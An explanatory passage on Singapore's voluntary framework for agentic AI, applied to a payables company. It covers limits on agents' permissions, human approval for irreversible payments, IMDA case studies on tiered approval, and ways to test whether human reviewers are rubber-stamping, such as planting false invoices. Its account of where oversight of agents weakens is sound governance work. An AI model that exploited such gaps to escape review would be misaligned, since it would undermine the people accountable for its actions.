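Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). It covers agents in every industry, unlike SAFR, which is for finance. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

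IMDA asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, and to prefer fixed limits over instructions in a prompt. It also asks them to require human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action. Taken literally, that would mean 200 approvals a day at the payables company. But IMDA also warns that constant oversight becomes impractical at scale, and describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. The payables design seems to fit that description.

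Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorts actions in much the same way. It scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sends a far larger share of its requests to people than the payables design does. At Dayos's 30% approval rate, the payables manager would have to approve 60 payments a day.

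In another case study, the data privacy company Terminal 3 sets its payroll agent's cap at the base salaries plus a margin before each monthly run. This works well for payroll because the company knows most of the total in advance.

IMDA also wants organisations to check that human oversight still works. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since a low rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers are approving everything. These figures are easy to collect, but a careful reviewer will also have a low rejection rate if the agent is nearly always right.

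The company could measure the manager's catch rate directly by planting false invoices, and Hsu and colleagues suggest a similar test. They also say that if the logs show people approving by reflex, an organisation should stop saying that a person approves every important action its agent takes. If the payables manager missed most of the planted invoices, only the fixed rules and the classifier would in effect be checking payments in the large tier. The company could then lower that tier's $25,000 limit so that more payments also went to the finance director.
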